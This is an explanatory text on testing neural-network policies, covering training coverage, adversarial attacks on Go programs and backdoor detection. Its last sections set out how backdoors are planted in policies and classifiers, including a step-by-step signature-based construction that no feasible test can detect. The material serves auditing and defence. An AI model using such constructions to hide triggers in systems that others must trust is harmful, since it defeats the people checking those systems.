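The certificate can also protect a system whose controller has not been repaired. In the racing simulation, a filter checked the state each steering command would lead to and switched to a backup controller if that state was not certified. The normal controller crashed in all five runs and the backup alone crashed in four, but the two never crashed when combined with the filter. The filter intervened 58 per cent of the time on average, so the normal controller's faults remained.

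### Testing the repair with a different search

The search used to make a repair is a poor test of that repair, because training has removed the faults that the search finds. Local attacks on the certificates could find no violations even though some remained, which the formal verifier then found.

Suppose the braking policy was repaired using states sampled at random between 90 and 100 metres, which reduced its weight to 4.78. The remaining fault covers 1.3 per cent of that strip, so another 100 random samples would miss it 26 per cent of the time. A linear bound over the strip reveals the fault at once, because the highest possible score is 7.8, at (100, 30). Reducing the weight to 4 lowers the highest score to zero, which proves that the policy never brakes in the strip.

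After a repair, a tester should rerun the original inputs and their variations, then the ordinary tests, and then run a new search that chooses inputs in a different way. If the repair was based on gradient searches, the new search could vary the behaviour of other drivers in a simulator. Its budget should be at least as large as that of the search that found the original fault. If the new search finds another fault and the tester trains the policy on that too, the final test needs to use a different method again.

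The new search should also look for the opposite error, where the policy keeps the same action after a change that should alter it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep the same answer when a change altered the correct label. To test a repaired policy for this error, the tester can start from a state where the action is right and change the state until the action should change. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second should brake for an obstacle 34 metres away, but not for one more than 40 metres away.

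## What the results show about the coverage of training

A search result alone is not enough to conclude that the training data lacked a situation where the search found an error, or that training prepared the policy for everything important if the search found none. People tend to assume both, and the word "coverage" adds to the confusion because it has three meanings.

### Three meanings of coverage

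Training coverage means which situations the training data contained and how densely it sampled them. The braking policy's training distances went up to 90 metres, so they spanned 90 per cent of the 100-metre domain.

Test coverage is how much the tests exercised. It can be measured by counting situations, such as the kinds of weather in a set of test drives, or parts of the network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold on at least one test input. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana introduced it in 2017 with DeepXplore, a testing tool. It is modeled on code coverage in software testing, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run.

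The volume ratio, which some papers also call coverage, compares a computed preimage with the true one, so it doesn't depend on the training data or the tests.

The braking policy can score well on all three without anyone noticing its fault:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the domain within the range of the training data | 90% |
| Neuron coverage of a single test at (95, 5) | 100% |
| Volume ratio of the under-approximation without splitting | 94% |

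The policy has one ReLU, and any test beyond 90 metres activates it. At (95, 5) the score is −45 and the policy correctly does not brake, so this one test passes and gives full neuron coverage.

Larger networks have the same problem. The Cartpole controller has 128 ReLUs, so 128 tests are enough to switch on every ReLU that can be switched on. But the ReLUs have up to 2¹²⁸ on/off combinations, and a fault may depend on a particular combination. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a set of tests for image classifiers. They found that it tended to make the tests worse, with fewer defects exposed, less natural-looking inputs and a more lopsided mix of predictions.

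Neuron coverage is more informative about the braking policy when it is computed on the training data, where it is zero. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the output of the neuron that feeds it. This neuron's output was always zero during training, so the weight of 8 is still its random initial value, unless the training method also shrinks unused weights. A neuron that stays off throughout training is therefore a warning sign, but the absence of such neurons doesn't show that training was thorough, because new inputs can still activate neurons in combinations that did not occur in training.

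### Missing data and wrong actions

All the braking policy's errors lie beyond 90 metres, where it had no training data, yet it is right on 81 per cent of that strip. This percentage depends on the weight that the data left undetermined:

| Weight on the last term | Share of the strip where the policy is right |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 100% |
| 5 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 81.0% |
| 20 | 31.6% |

The same training data could have produced any of these weights, so where data is missing, training did not determine the action. The action may still be right.

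The point where errors begin also does not reliably show where the training data ended. At 20 metres per second, needless braking starts at 97.1 metres, about 7 metres beyond the last training example.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy that often did well in situations its training data did not cover. The policy moves through random mazes to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. The researchers tested the policy in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the policy had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

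The failures were partly predictable. A simple statistical model that used only three distances in each maze predicted correctly in 82.4 per cent of cases whether the policy would reach the cheese. One of these distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after allowing for the number of steps between them.

Mini and colleagues also partly explained the successes. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a grid of activations, track where the cheese is. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The network had learned to locate cheese all over the maze, although its training had never required this.

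The training data also left the goal ambiguous, because going to the cheese and going to the top right corner earned the same reward in every training maze. A search for inputs that send the policy to the corner would find many mazes, but calling them errors requires knowing that the designers wanted the cheese.

Errors can also occur where training data was plentiful. The network may be too simple, the labels may be wrong, or the reward may favour behaviour the designers did not intend. If the braking policy's weight on speed were 1.7 instead of 2, it would fail to brake at (36, 20), well inside the range of its training data. The observation may also lack necessary information. A policy that cannot detect ice will sometimes brake too late on it, however many icy roads its training included. The driving agent described earlier, which braked on an empty road, was presumably trained on many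 empty roads.

To establish that a situation was missing from the training data, a tester needs the data or at least a description of how it was collected. With two inputs, the tester can easily check that (98, 20) is 8 metres beyond the data. With images, finding the nearest training example is harder. Rupprecht and colleagues note that backgrounds dominate a pixel-by-pixel comparison, so the closest recorded frame may show quite a different situation. Even if the situation was missing, something else may have caused the error. Changing the data, retraining and comparing the policies gives better evidence of the cause.

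### The agent trained among careful pedestrians

Rupprecht and colleagues inferred a gap in an agent's training from what was missing in the scenes they generated. To resemble data from real streets, where people rarely run in front of cars, they built a driving simulator in which pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The agent received four successive frames of 128 by 128 pixels, with each type of object marked in its own colour.

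They then searched for scenes in which the agent expected little future reward. The 16 samples they show suggest that the agent had learned about other cars, traffic lights and intersections. None showed the car about to hit a person, so they suspected that the agent had not learned how serious hitting someone is. They then ran the test described earlier, in which the agent hit pedestrians who were looking at their phones.

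The prediction came before the test and proved correct, which counts in its favour. But the generator may have been unable to draw a near-collision, because it learned from the agent's own driving, which would have included few or none if the pedestrians were careful. The samples could also have missed one by chance. If one low-value scene in ten ought to show an imminent collision, there is a 19 per cent chance that 16 random samples would include none.

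The collisions confirm that the agent was dangerous among distracted pedestrians, but they don't show why. It may have given collisions no special weight, or it may have detected the danger too late to stop. The paper doesn't report a collision rate or compare the agent with one trained among distracted pedestrians. If an agent trained that way had avoided people in the same test, the difference in training would be a much more convincing explanation.

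The researchers also knew what the training lacked because they had designed it. An outside auditor with the same 16 pictures would have had reason to run a test with careless pedestrians, but not enough evidence to say what the training data contained.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* makes the related point that even the most informative recordings from training may give little insight into an agent's behaviour elsewhere. Its method guides the agent into more varied, unseen states and shows people how the agent behaves there. In a user study, people did better with this method than with the comparison methods on one of two tasks that involved judging agents.

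### More varied training and more readable features

Researchers varied the number of different levels that agents trained on in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past saws, enemies and pits to reach a coin. They could control this number because a program generates the levels. They trained two agents at each of seven settings, from 100 to 100,000 levels.

For each agent, two researchers judged eight features (patterns of activity inside the network). They called a feature interpretable if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and affected the agent's estimate of success in a sensible way. For example, a background object should not change that estimate. The table gives averages over the agents and the judges.

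| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels, so training performance did not reveal these differences. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level lasted.

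The researchers proposed that people can interpret a network's features at some level of abstraction if, and only if, the training was varied enough at that level (the diversity hypothesis). In CoinRun, the layout of objects varied from level to level, and the readable features were those that located objects. The game has only a few basic visual patterns and a few simple rules, and features related to either were much harder to interpret. The researchers suggested this is because varied training forces a network to learn features that generalise, and such features are more likely to make sense to people.

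The results fit this explanation, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

A tester can't judge training coverage from the pictures that inversion produces, because an unreadable picture may reflect an easy visual task rather than narrow training. The researchers ran gradient searches on an agent that had varied training and completed about 199 of every 200 levels, and they got featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Retraining with more varied artwork and adding noise to the images made no noticeable difference. They suspect that the game needs so little visual ability that an agent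 can rely on small configurations of pixels, which work on real screens but have unpredictable effects on other images.

### Go programs and positions that rarely arise

The strongest evidence about unusual situations comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers trained an opponent, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

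Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary for about 20 processor-days. It beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then used a fixed rule about passing to prevent this and trained another adversary.

The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 95.7 per cent of games against the version with the passing rule when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent against the version without the rule when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing well.

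Rings of this kind are rare in ordinary games, including the games KataGo plays against itself. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author reports that editing the board to break the ring removes the program's misjudgement in many positions, even if the other tactically important features stay the same. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. It doesn't show whether KataGo misjudges rings because it had too few training examples, but attempts to repair the program partly answer that question.

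KataGo's developer began adding such positions to the program's practice games in December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of the games started from them, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The program then defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against KataGo and two other defended programs. The table also includes an earlier result from May 2023. In the table, "search" means the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

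| Defence | Attack | Search | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
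| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an adversary and then retrained the program, which played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary. With enough search, the final program beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, still found a ring that beat it when it searched a moderate number of positions. The new adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, so the defence had made the program harder to beat.

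After retraining, the data did contain rings, and the program handled the kinds it had trained on. New adversaries still won with rings of a different size or with a different group of stones inside. To people, these differences are subtle and make the ring no harder to defend against, but the program did not generalise well from one kind to another. Coverage therefore depends on which situations the network generalises between, and thousands of examples of what people consider one situation can still leave it unprepared for the next example.

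The gift attack is even harder to explain by positions missing from training. KataGo unnecessarily gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, but the rule almost never affects the result. The network was probably trained on the shape many times and learned to ignore a detail that rarely mattered.

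The design of the network also affects the errors. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points first and from the whole board only gradually. To test whether this prevents programs from judging large rings, Tseng and colleagues trained one with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It still lost 78 per cent of games to a newly trained adversary, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause of the errors.

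Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two designs. They trained a convolutional network and a mixed network on the same million games between strong human players. Each then played 720 games against the ring adversary, starting from positions in which a ring had already formed. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.4 per cent of the time and the mixed network 23.9 per cent. Differences in training data cannot explain this gap, because both networks learned from the same games. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested had looked better before they trained a new adversary against it.

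Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because playing only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore strange positions. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks. The main obstacle is finding these attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the retraining in their nine rounds.

People can use the ring attack without a computer. *Human games* records that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games, and beat it again after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally decide the game. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said during a livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to Ifeng's *Eight-Time Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI* (2026). His remark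 agrees with Pelrine's games but is not a test of the claim.

Some defeats do not reveal such a weakness. *Shin Jin-seo Comes from Behind to Beat KataGo* (Kang, 2026) reports that Shin, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026, *Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo*). In the second game, Shin simplified the opening and then protected the head start with careful conventional play. A strong player's success in holding on to a head start is not evidence of which positions the program's training lacked.

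### What an empty search can mean

A search that finds no input for the target action has at least four possible explanations, and different checks bear on each:

| Explanation | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| The policy never takes the action in the domain | An over-approximation of the preimage that turns out to be empty |
| The search is too weak | A copy of the policy with a known fault, which the search also misses |
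| The generator cannot draw the situation | A real frame of the situation that the generator fails to redraw |
| Someone built the trigger to be hard to find | Records of who trained the policy and how; searching may never help |

How much an empty result should reassure a tester depends on how often the search would have found the fault if it existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a policy has a fault like the braking policy's. A gradient search from 20 random starts finds that fault 88 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls to

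(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8) = 2.9 per cent.

If the tester instead uses a generator that can draw only distances up to 90 metres, the search will find nothing whether or not the fault exists. The chance that the fault exists therefore stays at 20 per cent, however many times the tester repeats the search.

Nobody knows the equivalent of the 88 per cent figure for a real policy. A tester can estimate it, as AuditBench did for language models, by planting known faults in copies of the policy and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds 18 of 20, then finding nothing in the original policy is evidence only against faults like the planted ones.

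Even a proof that the policy never takes the action doesn't show that training covered the domain. With a weight of 4 on its last term, the braking policy provably never brakes between 90 and 100 metres, although its training included no examples from that range. The proof establishes what the policy does there, which is usually what matters, but the policy may behave that way by luck, and retraining it on the same data could bring the fault back.

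### Triggers that someone has hidden

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a network to be set off by a particular input pattern, called the trigger. Suppose someone alters the braking policy so that it also brakes when the distance is exactly 73.4182 metres and the speed is exactly 11.9305 metres per second. With four decimal places, the domain has about 300 billion inputs, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need almost ten years to cover them. The score is unchanged everywhere else, so its gradient doesn't help locate the trigger. If the car's sensors report whole metres, however, the policy can never receive the trigger.

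Backdoors also cause errors that missing data does not explain. An attacker often plants one by adding examples that pair the trigger with the bad action to the training data. In 2020, Kiourti and colleagues used a method called TrojDRL to show that altering a very small part of an Atari agent's training data was enough to make a small patch on the screen trigger bad play. The agent misbehaves because its training covered the trigger. An auditor who receives only the unaltered part of the data would wrongly conclude that the trigger was missing from training.

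Trigger reconstruction is a form of inversion that tries to recover the pattern. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, looks for a single small patch that changes the decision on many ordinary images. To apply it to a policy with a fixed list of actions, a tester would take these steps:

1. Choose a target action and collect ordinary observations x.
2. Define a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there.
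3. Combine them with every observation as x′ = (1 − m)x + mp.
4. Adjust m and p by gradient steps to make the target action likely on all the combined observations, while penalising the sum of the numbers in m.
5. Repeat this for every action, and look for one that needs a much smaller mask than the others.

A small mask that forces an action is a reason to suspect a backdoor, but not proof of one. A small patch should be enough to produce a backdoored action, and other actions should need a larger change, but ordinary agents have small universal triggers too. The masks that Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin computed, described earlier, forced chosen actions more than 95 per cent of the time on agents nobody had tampered with. Running the same search on agents known to be clean would show how small a mask has to be before it is unusual.

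When agents compete, the trigger can be a sequence of movements instead of a patch. BACKDOORL, an attack from 2021, trains an agent to start losing when its opponent makes particular moves. PolicyCleanse, a detection method, looks for such triggers by training an opponent to find movements after which the agent's reward drops. These movements may differ from the attacker's and still set off the behaviour, which is enough to detect the backdoor. It is harder to tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness, because an opponent's movements can also make an untampered agent lose. Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker that fell over in front of an untampered runner and made it lose 86 per cent of its games.

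### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are infeasible to detect. They give different constructions against auditors who can only run the network and auditors who can also see its weights.

Their construction against auditors who can only run the network uses a digital signature, the technique that lets software check who sent a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key is infeasible. The backdoor works as follows:

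1. The attacker creates a secret key and a matching public procedure for checking signatures.
2. The attacker adds this procedure to an ordinary classifier. It treats some digits of the input as a message and others as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker changes an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature.

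Finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would amount to forging a signature, so no feasible number of test inputs will reveal the backdoor. Seeing some inputs that trigger it doesn't help anyone construct new ones.

The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The result is for classifiers, but the construction also applies to a single decision by a policy with a fixed list of actions, because choosing an action from a list has the same form as choosing a class.

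An auditor who can see the weights might notice the checking procedure and remove it, although even then they could not produce an input that triggers it. The other construction hides the backdoor from this auditor too. It applies to random Fourier features, a kind of learning in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a specially designed distribution and then trains the rest of the network honestly. Even with all the weights and the training data, the auditor could not feasibly tell the result from an honestly trained network, provided that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. A similar construction for a simple network with one layer of random ReLUs relies on a different hardness assumption.

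The proofs show that such backdoors can exist, but not that they are common or that every backdoor is hard to find. The construction that stays hidden from someone inspecting the weights covers only simple kinds of network, and the paper does not extend it to deep networks trained in the usual way. A hidden signature may also depend on the exact digits of the input, so rounding the input or adding noise could destroy it.

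The results matter most when one company trains a policy and another has to trust it. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make one survive gradient descent. The second company can instead run the training itself, or supply the random numbers and check each step. Either approach also gives it the training data, and examining that data is the only direct way to find out which situations it contained.
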